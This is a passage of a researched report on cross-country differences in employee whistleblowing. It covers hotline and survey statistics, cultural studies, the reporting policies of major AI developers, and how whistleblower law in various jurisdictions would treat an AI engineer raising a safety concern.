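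Samples that scored high on one motive for keeping quiet usually scored high on the others, with correlations between sample averages from 0.44 to 0.78. This pattern could come from a national habit of choosing high numbers on surveys or from a real national tendency to keep quiet.

Careful questionnaire design can reduce the problem. *Safety sans frontières* tested a safety culture questionnaire written for air traffic control on 5,176 operational staff and 1,230 managers in 17 European countries, and found that it worked consistently across countries and occupations. General questions about silence are harder to make equivalent when people in every kind of job answer them.

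Another option is to compare motives within each country, because a habit of choosing high numbers should raise them all by about the same amount. Protecting others scored 0.54 points higher than resignation in the Chinese sample and 0.41 points higher in the Danish sample. Among English-speaking Canadians, resignation scored 0.18 points higher than protecting others. On this comparison, China and Denmark look alike, although China is hierarchical and Denmark is among the least hierarchical countries in the world.

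## Do employees report wrongdoing at different rates in different countries?

Company logs are a poor measure of how often employees report wrongdoing. Companies with headquarters in North America log more than twice as many internal reports per employee as companies from Europe or Asia. Because the United States and Canada score low on power distance, this seems to support the idea that people in hierarchical countries keep quiet. But when researchers ask employees directly, hierarchical India ranks at or near the top both for reporting misconduct and for retaliation against those who report it.

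### What company hotlines record

NAVEX, an American company that sells whistleblowing hotlines and the software that runs them, publishes one of the largest counts of whistleblowing reports. Its *Regional Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX calculated the number of reports per employee at each organisation and took the median, so that a few unusual customers would not distort the result.

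| Headquarters | Median reports per 100 employees | Middle half of organisations | Median share of reports that are anonymous | Median delay before reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 1.86 | 0.80 to 4.99 | 52% | 7 days |
| Asia-Pacific | 0.83 | 0.33 to 2.61 | about 60% | 14 days |
| Europe | 0.77 | 0.38 to 1.64 | about 60% | 13 days |

South American companies have the highest median, 2.85, although most South American countries score high on power distance. NAVEX sets that figure aside because it has few customers there. NAVEX's Asia-Pacific region also includes Australasia and the Middle East, so it combines some of the world's least and most hierarchical countries.

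Reporting rates differ more between companies in one region than between regions. A quarter of North American companies log fewer than 0.80 reports per 100 employees, about the European median, and another quarter log more than 4.99. Europe's median rose 45 per cent, from 0.53 in 2022 to 0.77 in 2025. National culture does not change that fast, but in three years companies can install better reporting systems or publicize them, and NAVEX's mix of customers can change.

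These rates are for companies grouped by the location of their headquarters, so a report from the Bengaluru office of a Californian AI developer would count as North American. North American companies received 92.6 per cent of all reports, but only 82.8 per cent of reports came from North America. At least 9.8 per cent of all reports therefore came from people elsewhere reporting to North American companies, which is more than the 7.4 per cent that all other companies received together.

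Reporting rates also depend on which reports companies record. Some companies log only reports made through the hotline or web form, while others also log concerns raised by email or in person with a manager. European companies that log reports from every route have a median of 0.95 per 100 employees, compared with 0.50 for those that log only hotline and web reports. Some of that difference may come from employees actually reporting more, because companies that log everything may also do more to encourage reports.

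The same split exists in North America, where the median is about 2.6 for companies that log everything and 1.1 for those that don't. The median for European companies that log everything is therefore close to that for North American companies that don't. But among companies that keep records the same way, the North American median is still more than twice the European one, so record-keeping probably explains only part of the gap. It could explain more if managers at North American companies more diligently record what people tell them. Routes other than the hotline and the web supplied 42 per cent of reports at North American companies and 27 per cent at European ones.

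NAVEX also left out organisations with fewer than ten reports in the year. A company with 500 employees needs two reports per 100 employees to reach ten, so small companies with low reporting rates are missing and the medians are too high. The error is largest where such companies are most common.

### Names, delays and results

NAVEX treats a low share of anonymous reports as a sign of trust, since employees who trust the system have less reason to hide their identity. When reports are grouped by company headquarters, North America has the lowest anonymous share, at 52 per cent. When they are grouped by where they came from, Europe has the lowest share, at 50 per cent, followed by North America at 55 per cent. People in Europe seem at least as willing as North Americans to give their names, even though companies based in Europe receive a higher share of anonymous reports than those based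 in North America.

The five-point gap is weak evidence, though, because many companies get only a few reports from Europe. A company with a single report has an anonymity rate of either 0 or 100 per cent, and rates among the middle 80 per cent of companies span that whole range.

Investigators cannot easily ask an anonymous reporter for details. At the median organisation, only 31 per cent of anonymous reporters returned to the system after filing. Investigators confirmed about half of named reports but only a little over a third of anonymous ones.

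NAVEX suggests that North Americans report sooner because they trust their employers to act. The subject of the complaint could also matter, since the median delay ranges from 5 to 15 days across NAVEX's six categories of complaint and the mix of complaints differs between regions.

The difference in how companies act on confirmed reports is more telling. Companies based in Asia-Pacific took no action on 24.5 per cent of confirmed reports, against 13.3 per cent in North America. Employees who notice this have good reason to think speaking up is futile, whatever they believe about hierarchy. In the 33-country survey by Knoll and colleagues, resignation was one of the two motives for silence associated with power distance, and a poor record of acting on reports might cause some of that resignation.

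### Why a high count can be good or bad news

A count of reports combines at least three things:

Logged reports = incidents × share that people report × share that the company logs

The table applies this to three invented offices of 100 people.

| Office | Incidents in a year | Share reported | Share logged | Logged reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 50% | 100% | 2 |
| B | 10 | 20% | 100% | 2 |
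| C | 4 | 50% | 50% | 1 |

Offices A and B look identical, although staff in B don't report four out of five incidents. Office C looks half as open as A, but its staff behave the same way. Chance also affects report counts more in small offices. At the North American median, an office of 50 people would log about one report a year.

Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* describes how compliance officers struggle with the same ambiguity, and summarises a study by Stubben and Welch that tried to resolve it. The study, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. A 2018 version found that companies whose use of their reporting system was one standard deviation higher had 3.8 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid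 9.1 per cent less in settlements. In a press release from NAVEX Global (2019), which supplied the data, Welch said that more reports suggest a healthier workplace culture.

NAVEX has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The study is correlational, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. Its measure of "use" combined the number of reports with how much detail people gave and how often management followed up. All the companies were American, so the study doesn't show whether a low count in Germany or Japan is a bad sign.

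Investigators confirm a similar share of reports in every region, at 41 to 45 per cent for the typical company. If North Americans simply complained more about trivial things, we would expect investigators there to confirm a smaller share of reports. But North Americans could still report more because there is more wrongdoing or because they are more willing to report it.

NAVEX's regional totals are very weak evidence of how often engineers at AI developers report safety problems, because few of the reports concern problems of that kind. At the typical organisation, more than half of reports concern workplace conduct, such as harassment, discrimination or pay. Only 0.69 per cent of all reports, about 16,000 or four per organisation, concern the quality or safety of a product, the category that seems closest to an unfinished safety test.

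### Asking the witnesses

A survey can avoid part of the ambiguity by asking people whether they saw misconduct and, if so, whether they reported it. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, surveyed 75,495 employees this way in 42 countries between August 2022 and January 2023. According to its report, *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023), 65 per cent of employees in the median country had seen at least one of 26 kinds of misconduct in the past year. Of those, 72 per cent reported it, and 46 per cent of those who reported it perceived retaliation.

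Together, these medians imply that out of 100 employees, about 65 see misconduct, 47 report it and 22 believe they suffered for doing so. The typical company in NAVEX's data logs 1.65 reports per 100 employees worldwide, so the survey's figure of 47 is nearly 30 times as high. Either most reports are conversations that nobody logs, or people overstate how often they speak up.

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative notes in *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023) that employees prefer to report to someone they know. In *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*, Wetherell and Pendell describe Gallup polling in which nine in ten employees said they would report unethical behaviour, but only 40 per cent of those who knew of some had done so.

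Other international surveys report different rates. The Institute of Business Ethics (2024) surveyed more than 12,000 working adults in 16 countries. According to Dental Nursing's *Bullying and harassment go unreported in the workplace*, a quarter of them knew of misconduct, and a third of that group did not report it. Of those who did not report, 34 per cent cited fear for their jobs and 34 per cent cited doubt that their employer would act. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on 1.2 million responses from staff at 98 companies in 58 countries, found that half of those who witness misconduct do not report it.

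| Survey | Share of witnesses who reported |
|---|---|
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative | 72% |
| Institute of Business Ethics | about 67% |
| Ethisphere | about 50% |
| Gallup | 40% |

The wording probably explains some of this. A list of 26 kinds of misconduct reminds people of incidents that a general question would miss, which may be why 65 per cent said they had seen misconduct in one survey and only 25 per cent in another. The surveys differ by up to 32 percentage points, about as much as many countries differ within a single survey. Figures for different countries therefore cannot be compared unless they come from the same survey.

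Rates of retaliation vary just as much. In Britain, 29 per cent of those who raised concerns faced retaliation, according to an Institute of Business Ethics survey of 753 people cited in Portfolio Adviser's *Employees ‘fear retaliation’ as workplace bullying and sexual harassment goes unreported*. In a survey by the consultancy EY, 16 per cent of employees and four in ten board members had faced retaliation or seen someone else suffer it. EY's *Global Integrity Report* also found that 43 per cent of board members had kept quiet about a concern in the past two years, against 19 per cent of employees. One would expect the opposite if people kept quiet mainly because they were low in a hierarchy, though board members may also see more wrongdoing.

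### India at the top of both lists

The simple account is that hierarchy makes people afraid to speak up, so countries with high power distance should have low reporting rates. The table shows the countries that the Ethics & Compliance Initiative singles out as having the highest and lowest rates in Asia. It also includes Egypt, which has the highest rate in Africa and the Middle East, and two other large countries.

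| Country | Power distance | Share of witnesses who reported |
|---|---|---|
| India | 77 | 90% |
| Egypt | 80 (score for the Arab region) | 84% |
| China | 80 | 63% |
| United States | 40 | 62% |
| Japan | 54 | 49% |

India also had the highest rate of perceived retaliation of the 42 countries, at 74 per cent, followed by Egypt at 61 per cent. Out of 100 Indian witnesses, about 90 reported what they saw and 67 believed they suffered retaliation for it. In the United States the figures were 62 and 33. Perceived retaliation does not follow power distance closely either. The rate was 58 per cent in Germany, which scores 35 on power distance, but only 38 per cent in Russia, which scores 93, and 30 per cent in Brazil, which scores 69.

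Sampling error can't explain India's position. The survey had 933 Indian respondents, more than half of whom had seen misconduct, so the margin of error on the 90 per cent is at most about three points. India also came first in the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), which covered 18 countries. That year, 82 per cent of Indian witnesses reported misconduct, and 74 per cent of those who reported it perceived retaliation. Russia had the lowest reporting rate, at 37 per cent, and China had the lowest rate of perceived retaliation, at 29 per cent.

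One explanation is that reporting misconduct often doesn't challenge authority. An employee who tells the boss that a colleague is falsifying expenses is supporting the hierarchy, and a deferential employee may see doing so as a duty. But the engineer in Bengaluru who has noticed an unfinished safety test may embarrass the people above her by reporting it. The survey's overall rate combines all 26 kinds of misconduct, so it cannot separate these cases.

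Grouping may also inflate the reporting rate wherever misconduct is common, because employees who see several kinds have more chances to report at least one. If people report each kind of misconduct they see with a probability of 50 per cent, half of those who saw one kind would count as reporters, but 87.5 per cent of those who saw three would, even though they are no more outspoken. They would also have more chances to be counted as having suffered retaliation, since the survey includes people who perceived it after only some of their reports.

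Another possible reason is the sample, which came from an online panel whose Indian members are probably more urban and better educated than India's workforce as a whole. An AI developer's Indian staff would be too, so this bias might make the figure more relevant to such a company. Some panel members may also tend to answer yes, which would raise a country's figures for both reporting and retaliation.

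The simple account still fails, because even if India's true reporting rate were 25 points lower than measured, it would be above the American one. The high rate of retaliation is also compatible with the 1997 staff survey that Huang and colleagues analysed, in which Indian and American employees chose "no opinion" about equally often. If the pattern carries over to the Indian offices of AI developers, which nobody has tested, the main problem there may be retaliation against staff who report.

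Country rankings from these surveys can also shift quickly. Between 2020 and 2022, the reporting rate fell from 71 to 62 per cent in the United States and from 76 to 63 per cent in China, while perceived retaliation in the United States fell from 71 to 53 per cent. Changes that large in two years must come from working conditions, the economy or the survey itself. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative has used different firms to collect its data, and its global medians for 2020 and 2022 are not comparable because the 2020 survey covered only ten countries.

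The 2022–23 wave still seems to be the latest with figures for many countries. A newer Ethics & Compliance Initiative publication (2025) covers only the United States, where it also found that fewer witnesses reported misconduct than in 2020. In the 2022–23 wave, 72 per cent of witnesses worldwide reported misconduct, but the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024) found that only 8 per cent of employees thought they worked in a strong speak-up culture. Many people evidently report misconduct without feeling that their employer welcomes it.

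### Which route people prefer

Countries may differ more in how people want to report wrongdoing than in whether they do. In *Cultural orientation and attitudes towards different forms of whistleblowing*, Park, Blenkinsopp and colleagues (2008) surveyed 759 social science undergraduates: 284 in South Korea, 230 in Turkey and 245 in Britain. The students read about a man who finds out by chance that his company's sales department has evaded tax by manipulating its accounts. They rated, from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 5 (strongly approve), what they would think of him if he reported it in various ways.

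The researchers compared three pairs of ways an employee could report wrongdoing: inside or outside the company, anonymously or by name, and through official channels or informally to someone he trusted. The table shows how much more the students approved of the first option in each pair.

| Students | Internal over external | Anonymous over named | Formal over informal |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
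| Turkey | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Britain | 1.59 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

All three groups preferred internal, anonymous and formal reporting, and on average none of them approved of reporting outside the company. The South Koreans had a much stronger preference for anonymity than the other two groups, while the British had the strongest preference for internal and formal reporting.

Individuals again differed much more than countries did. South Korean students rated anonymous reporting 3.23 on average and British students rated it 2.99, with a standard deviation of about 1 in both groups. A random South Korean student would rate it higher than a random British student about 57 times in 100.

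Park and colleagues also tested whether culture explained the differences. They measured how much each student put personal goals ahead of the group's and how much each accepted hierarchy. Of 72 links tested between these orientations and attitudes to reporting, 21 were statistically significant, when about four would be expected by chance. Most were weak, and some ran in opposite directions in different countries. Self-reliant students who saw themselves as other people's equals approved less of named reporting in Britain and more of it in Turkey. Among South Koreans, the orientations explained at most about 2 per cent of the variation in any attitude.

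They concluded that nationality mattered more than cultural orientation and suggested looking at law, the job market and the economy. Their example is Japanese executives, who typically spend their whole career at one company and so cannot risk losing that job over a report. Japan's low reporting rate in the later surveys fits this explanation but does not prove it.

*The influence of country of origin and espoused national culture* found more evidence that culture matters. It gave 432 accounting students in two countries a case involving their immediate supervisor, which is closer to the engineer's problem than tax evasion in another department. Both the students' country and their personal cultural values influenced whom they would tell.

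Neither study measured actual reporting. Park's students judged another person's conduct, and they had little or no career at risk. Gallup found a gap between what employees say they would do and what they do, so these studies are better evidence of which channels people find acceptable than of how many would use them. An employer with a South Korean office might reasonably conclude from them that an anonymous channel is worth having there, but it would need its own records to find out whether staff trust it.

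## What channels do AI developers offer for safety concerns, and does protection depend on the country?

Most large Western AI developers give staff a way to report a safety concern without going through their manager, and their written promises are fairly similar. The legal protection behind those promises varies much more by location. An engineer who warns of a danger that breaks no law is protected in London and New York, conditionally protected in San Francisco, and probably unprotected in Tokyo, Seoul, Singapore or Bengaluru.

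Few AI developers publish their whistleblowing policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies and lists a public policy for only two, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 OpenAI was the only one, according to the campaign post *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*.

### Two routes at OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) published the current version of its Raising Concerns Policy in January. It applies to anyone who works for the company or its subsidiaries in any country, including interns and contractors. OpenAI asks contractors to go to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI staff or is an emergency.

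OpenAI's policy separates two kinds of concern. Misconduct means breaking a law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk in the workplace. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers or society. OpenAI's examples include gaps in its launch process and failure to follow its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Staff can therefore use the policy to report a danger even when no law has been broken, but OpenAI handles AI safety concerns differently from misconduct.

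| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where to raise it | Manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators or the Integrity Line | Ordinary discussion at work, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| What follows | An investigation | A review by Compliance and subject experts, which OpenAI does not consider a formal investigation |
| Timing | Acknowledgement within two business days, update within 30 days | No deadline; Compliance reports back when the review ends |
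| Who else may hear of it | The board's Audit Committee | Senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |

The engineer in Bengaluru would not know which kind of concern she had. Describing an unfinished test as complete could be misconduct if it was deliberate, but it is an AI safety concern if it was a mistake or a judgement call. She can report either kind to the Integrity Line without classifying it herself, but whether it is investigated depends on how Compliance classifies it.

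Timing is a bigger problem. If she reports on Tuesday, an acknowledgement within two business days might not arrive until Thursday, when the company plans to release the model. Her best chance of stopping the release is still to talk to someone who can delay it.

OpenAI prefers ordinary discussion because safety concerns take a lot of context to evaluate. This preference is reasonable, and many concerns are probably disagreements between competent people. But the review assesses whether the right people made the decision with enough information, so Compliance could close the case because the decision-makers knew the test had stopped early, even if they made a bad decision.

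OpenAI also asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If so, disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong. An employee who already thinks it is improper to question her superiors may take this as a reason to drop the matter, although nobody has studied whether staff read it that way.

Staff can report anonymously through OpenAI's Integrity Line, and Compliance can use it to ask them questions without learning who they are. They may also report to any government body authorised to receive such reports, without telling OpenAI first. What they can tell newspapers is more restricted. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement of the policy that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

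OpenAI's appendix adds terms for the European Union, Ireland, India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The terms for India cover only sexual harassment. OpenAI says it omits countries where local law adds nothing or does not apply to the company. Britain, Japan and Singapore are missing. British law still protects staff there, but they won't learn that from the appendix.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

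Anthropic's public policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic (2026) released the latest version to staff in February and to the public on 24 March. It adds reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal route could help someone like the engineer, who suspects a problem but may have misunderstood what she saw.

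Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for staff: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A danger that doesn't breach that policy fits the forum better than the anonymous channel. The company told the Future of Life Institute that a separate internal policy covers violations of law and of company policies and standards, and that its whistleblowing rules also cover credible safety concerns that involve no breach of a specific policy. Outsiders cannot check this because the separate policy is not public.

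The first public version of Anthropic's whistleblowing policy was not complete, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI insiders who want to raise concerns. Anthropic wrote it for employees and board members, although AIWI thought it also seemed to cover research partners and outside evaluators. The anonymous channel ran on software from NAVEX, a hotline company.

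Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google tells staff in its code of conduct that they can go to their manager, HR, the ethics team or the Alphabet Helpline, or to a government agency if they believe someone has broken the law. Alphabet's *Code of Conduct* forbids retaliation against anyone who reports a possible violation, but employees of subsidiaries follow their own employer's code.

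A Google employee with a misconduct concern about the chief executive or another very senior manager may also write to the Audit Committee of Alphabet's board, anonymously or by name. The company's code of conduct gives a postal address in California, so a letter from an office abroad, such as Bengaluru, could arrive too late to raise a concern about a release only days away.

In a late 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind described much stronger policies than its public documents do. It said its policies covered reports of credible safety concerns, even where no specific policy was violated, and reports of misleading claims about AI to regulators or the public. It also reported that it acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that staff may go to the board or a regulator if it misses a deadline.

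Meta keeps its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy private and summarises it in its code of conduct. It told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a further procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and specific and substantial dangers to the public. Staff would be able to report anonymously, and all reports would go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. One weakness is that many reports would presumably concern work that the Chief AI Officer oversees.

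The institute's surveys covered which types of worker each policy protects, such as contractors and former staff, but not which countries it applies in. They therefore don't show whether staff in India at Anthropic, Google or Meta have the same protection as their American colleagues.

### xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers

xAI does not publish its whistleblowing policy. In the 2025 survey, it reported that the policy covered only violations of laws and regulations, and protected outside disclosure only to a competent regulator. Staff could report anonymously, but the policy specified no technical measures to hide their identity. Based on these answers, an xAI engineer worried about a lawful but dangerous model would have no channel designed for that concern. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey.

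The French company Mistral says it has a whistleblowing policy and an anonymous channel, but does not publish the policy. Among the Chinese developers, Alibaba's code of ethics tells employees to report violations of law or company policy to a compliance officer and promises no retaliation. The institute found no public policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai, and Z.ai skipped the survey's questions on whistleblowing. Both companies may still have internal rules, since Chinese firms face less pressure to publish them.

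### How outside assessors scored the policies

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, based on public documents and survey answers. It took most of the items from the EU's whistleblowing directive and two sets of international guidelines, and added some specific to AI. The overall score is the average of the scores for five groups of items.

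| Group of items | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and who can use them (8 items) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation (7) | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation (5) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions (4) | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

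Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0. The institute gave no points where it had no information, so these scores partly reflect how much each company discloses.

The order of the top three means little, because it depends on a few debatable scores. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy describes such communication. Correcting this would raise OpenAI's total by 0.25, to about 5.6. OpenAI also scored 0 for protecting reports to AI safety bodies and regulators, although its policy names the California Attorney General's hotline as a place to report potentially catastrophic safety issues. With full marks on both items, OpenAI would score about 6.1 and come first. Google scored 0 and 2 for meeting deadlines, although it had reported deadlines in the survey. The gap between the top four and everyone else is too large for such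 changes to close.

None of the AI companies assessed earned a point for tracking how reports turn out, how many are anonymous or how often people suffer retaliation. None earned a point for monitoring retaliation for at least a year after an investigation, although OpenAI may check on some reporters after 30 to 45 days. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI had not committed to doing so by December 2025. Without figures broken down by country, outsiders cannot tell whether staff in Bengaluru use the channels as much as staff in California.

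Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. On risk governance, which includes speaking up, Anthropic scored 49 per cent, OpenAI 35, xAI 16, Meta 15 and Google DeepMind 12.

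Anthropic and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, both scored 90 per cent on one criterion, speak-up culture. Anthropic had promised anonymous reporting to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and a route to board members if the report concerned that officer. It had also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising a company, in ways that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

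G42 is based in the Emirates, part of the Arab region, which scores high on power distance. G42's score suggests that a company in a hierarchical country can write rules as good as a Californian company's. But Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which they caution may not reflect practice. They also looked only at the frameworks, so a company that puts its whistleblowing rules in a separate document could score badly. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July.

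AIWI says that internal policies rarely give staff rights they can enforce in court, and that most American technology companies can dismiss people without giving a reason. It also says that more than 90 per cent of retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. That share does not show that internal reporting is riskier, because if 95 of every 100 whistleblowers report internally first, they will make up about 95 per cent of the cases even if outside reporting is just as dangerous.

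### One concern under eleven sets of rules

To compare the laws, suppose the unfinished test measured whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Managers stopped the test early, described it accurately and broke no rule. The engineer still believes the release is dangerous. She tells the head of safety, and the company fires her for it.

| Place | Does the law protect a report of a danger that breaks no law? | Position in December 2026 |
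|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic and her job involves managing such risks | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
| Illinois | Yes | General whistleblower law in force; AI law SB 315 starts in 2027 |
| New York | Yes | General labour law in force; RAISE Act starts in 2027 |
| EU directive | No, but the AI Act makes many dangers possible breaches | Covers AI Act breaches since August 2026 |
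| Ireland and France | Yes | National laws in force |
| Britain | Yes | Employment Rights Act 1996 in force |
| Japan | No | Amended law due to start on 1 December 2026 |
| South Korea | No | Public interest whistleblower law in force |
| India | No | No general law for private companies |
| Singapore | No | No general law |
| China | No | No general law; scattered provisions |

California's SB 53 is the first of these laws written for AI developers. It protects staff who report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with the power to fix the problem. The report must concern a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An engineer worried about a biological weapon could meet that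 test, but one worried that a chatbot encourages self-harm in a few users probably would not be protected unless the company had also broken a law.

SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who finds evidence of such a risk is not covered. The law requires large developers to give covered staff an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on what the company is doing about their report. The updates address the fear that speaking up is futile, which surveys of employee silence have linked to power distance. OpenAI's published policy does not mention monthly updates for safety concerns.

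Ordinary employment law in New York and Illinois offers broader protection. It covers employees in any job who reasonably or in good faith believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no 50-casualty threshold. Illinois's SB 315 adds provisions almost identical to California's. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that both states' AI laws take effect at the start of 2027. The Future of Life Institute's list of AI whistleblowing provisions includes California's and Illinois's but none from New York's RAISE Act, so a New York engineer would still rely on the general law.

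### Europe

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in many areas, including product safety and privacy. It covers reasonable suspicions and breaches that are very likely to happen, so an employee can report a misleading document before it is public. Employers with 50 or more workers must run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

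Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A developer that stopped testing a model for weapons risks too early might have failed in that duty, so an engineer could report her concern as a suspected breach even if nobody had lied. Where a country's law protects only reports of lawbreaking, protection for AI staff depends heavily on how much AI regulation the country has.

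The European AI Office, which enforces these rules for general-purpose models, opened a whistleblowing tool in November 2025. People who work with a model's developer can use it to report anonymously in any official EU language and exchange messages with the office afterwards.

Some member states go further than the directive. OpenAI's appendix lists actions that endanger health or safety among the wrongdoings that Irish staff may report. French law covers threats to the public interest, so Mistral's staff have some protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, even though the company keeps its policy private.

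The appendix applies its EU terms only in member states where OpenAI has at least 50 employees. In the directive, that threshold applies to the duty to run an internal reporting channel, while protection from retaliation applies whatever the employer's size. An employee in a small OpenAI office in the EU therefore has more legal protection than she would think from reading the appendix.

British law protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, as long as they reasonably believe this and reasonably believe that reporting it is in the public interest. The danger doesn't have to involve a broken law. Dismissing a worker for such a report is automatically unfair from the first day of the job. The protection is strongest for reports to an employer or a regulator on the government's list, and reports to a newspaper must meet stricter conditions. Britain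 has no dedicated AI regulator, so it is less obvious which outside body a worker at an AI developer should tell.

### Asia

Amendments to Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act, effective 1 December 2026, require courts to presume that a dismissal or disciplinary action within a year of a report was retaliation. Managers who retaliate in these ways can go to prison, and companies face fines of up to 30 million yen. But the act protects only reports of offences, or of conduct that can lead to penalties, under several hundred listed laws. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no penalties, so a report of a breach would not qualify. Dismissing an engineer for making such a report could be unfair under ordinary employment law, but the whistleblower act would not protect her.

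South Korea's law is similar. It protects people who report threats to public health, safety and other public interests, but only if the conduct is punishable under a listed law. Whistleblowers can report anonymously through a lawyer, and the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission can order an employer to reinstate them. The AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives engineers in South Korea more rules to cite than engineers in Japan have, but people who report a breach of it are protected only if the act is on the list.

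India has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Its parliament passed a Whistle Blowers Protection Act in 2014, but that act covers wrongdoing by public servants, and the government has not brought it into force. The Companies Act requires listed companies, and some that take deposits or borrow heavily, to let employees report concerns and to protect them from victimisation. These requirements may well not apply to the Indian subsidiary of a foreign AI developer.

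Singapore protects people who report corruption or workplace hazards, and its stock exchange requires listed companies to have a whistleblowing policy, but none of these rules clearly covers a risk that an AI model poses to the public. China's Work Safety Law forbids retaliation against employees who report unsafe working conditions. Its Cybersecurity Law allows anyone to report threats to network security and promises confidentiality. The incident reporting duties that the Future of Life Institute lists for China apply to the companies themselves and mainly concern unlawful content.

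### Law and culture overlap

The five Asian countries in this comparison have weaker protection and higher power distance scores than the United States and Britain, so a survey of speaking up there canneasily separate the effects of law and deference. France does not fit this pattern because it scores high on power distance but protects whistleblowers broadly. India's high reporting rate suggests that weak legal protection does not always keep people quiet.

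American law probably would not cover the engineer in Bengaluru, even if she works for an American company. Courts usually presume that a state's employment laws apply only to work done in that state, and SB 53 does not clearly extend to staff abroad. Her contract may also be with an Indian subsidiary. She could send an anonymous report to the European AI Office if the company offers its model in the EU, but she would find it hard to use European law to get her job back in India.

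If an engineer in India and a colleague in London sent the same message to the head of safety and both lost their jobs, the colleague could take the company to an employment tribunal as a whistleblower. The engineer would have to rely mainly on the company's promise not to retaliate and whatever protection India's general employment law gives her.

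## What has happened when staff at AI developers raised concerns?

In the cases that became public, staff at AI developers usually raised their concerns internally first, and the companies mostly changed course only after journalists became involved. But concerns that a manager quietly fixed rarely become public. Published accounts also seldom mention the nationality or office of the person who spoke up, so they are poor evidence about culture.

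### A survey of insiders

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) surveyed staff at frontier AI developers in 2025. Its founder, Karl Koch, described the early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded that August while the survey was still open. AIWI had sent a separate link for each company through its network and published an open call. Koch did not say how many people had answered.

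About 55 per cent of respondents did not know about the whistleblowing policy their employer claimed to have. Most had received no training on it. More than 90 per cent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and none were confident that a government would understand a report or act on it.

Roughly half had little confidence in their own ability to judge how serious a risk was, which is a different obstacle from fear or futility. The engineer in Bengaluru might trust her manager completely and still say nothing, because she cannot tell whether it matters that a test stopped after a third of its runs. Koch said that one senior person in a safety role rated this uncertainty as an extremely high barrier, while junior staff often rated it lower. He warned that the pattern might come from a small sample.

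The percentages are hard to interpret without the number of respondents. If 20 people answered, 55 per cent would be 11 people, and the true figure among all staff could plausibly be from a third to three quarters, even if AIWI had picked the 20 at random. With 100 respondents, the range would be about 45 to 64 per cent.

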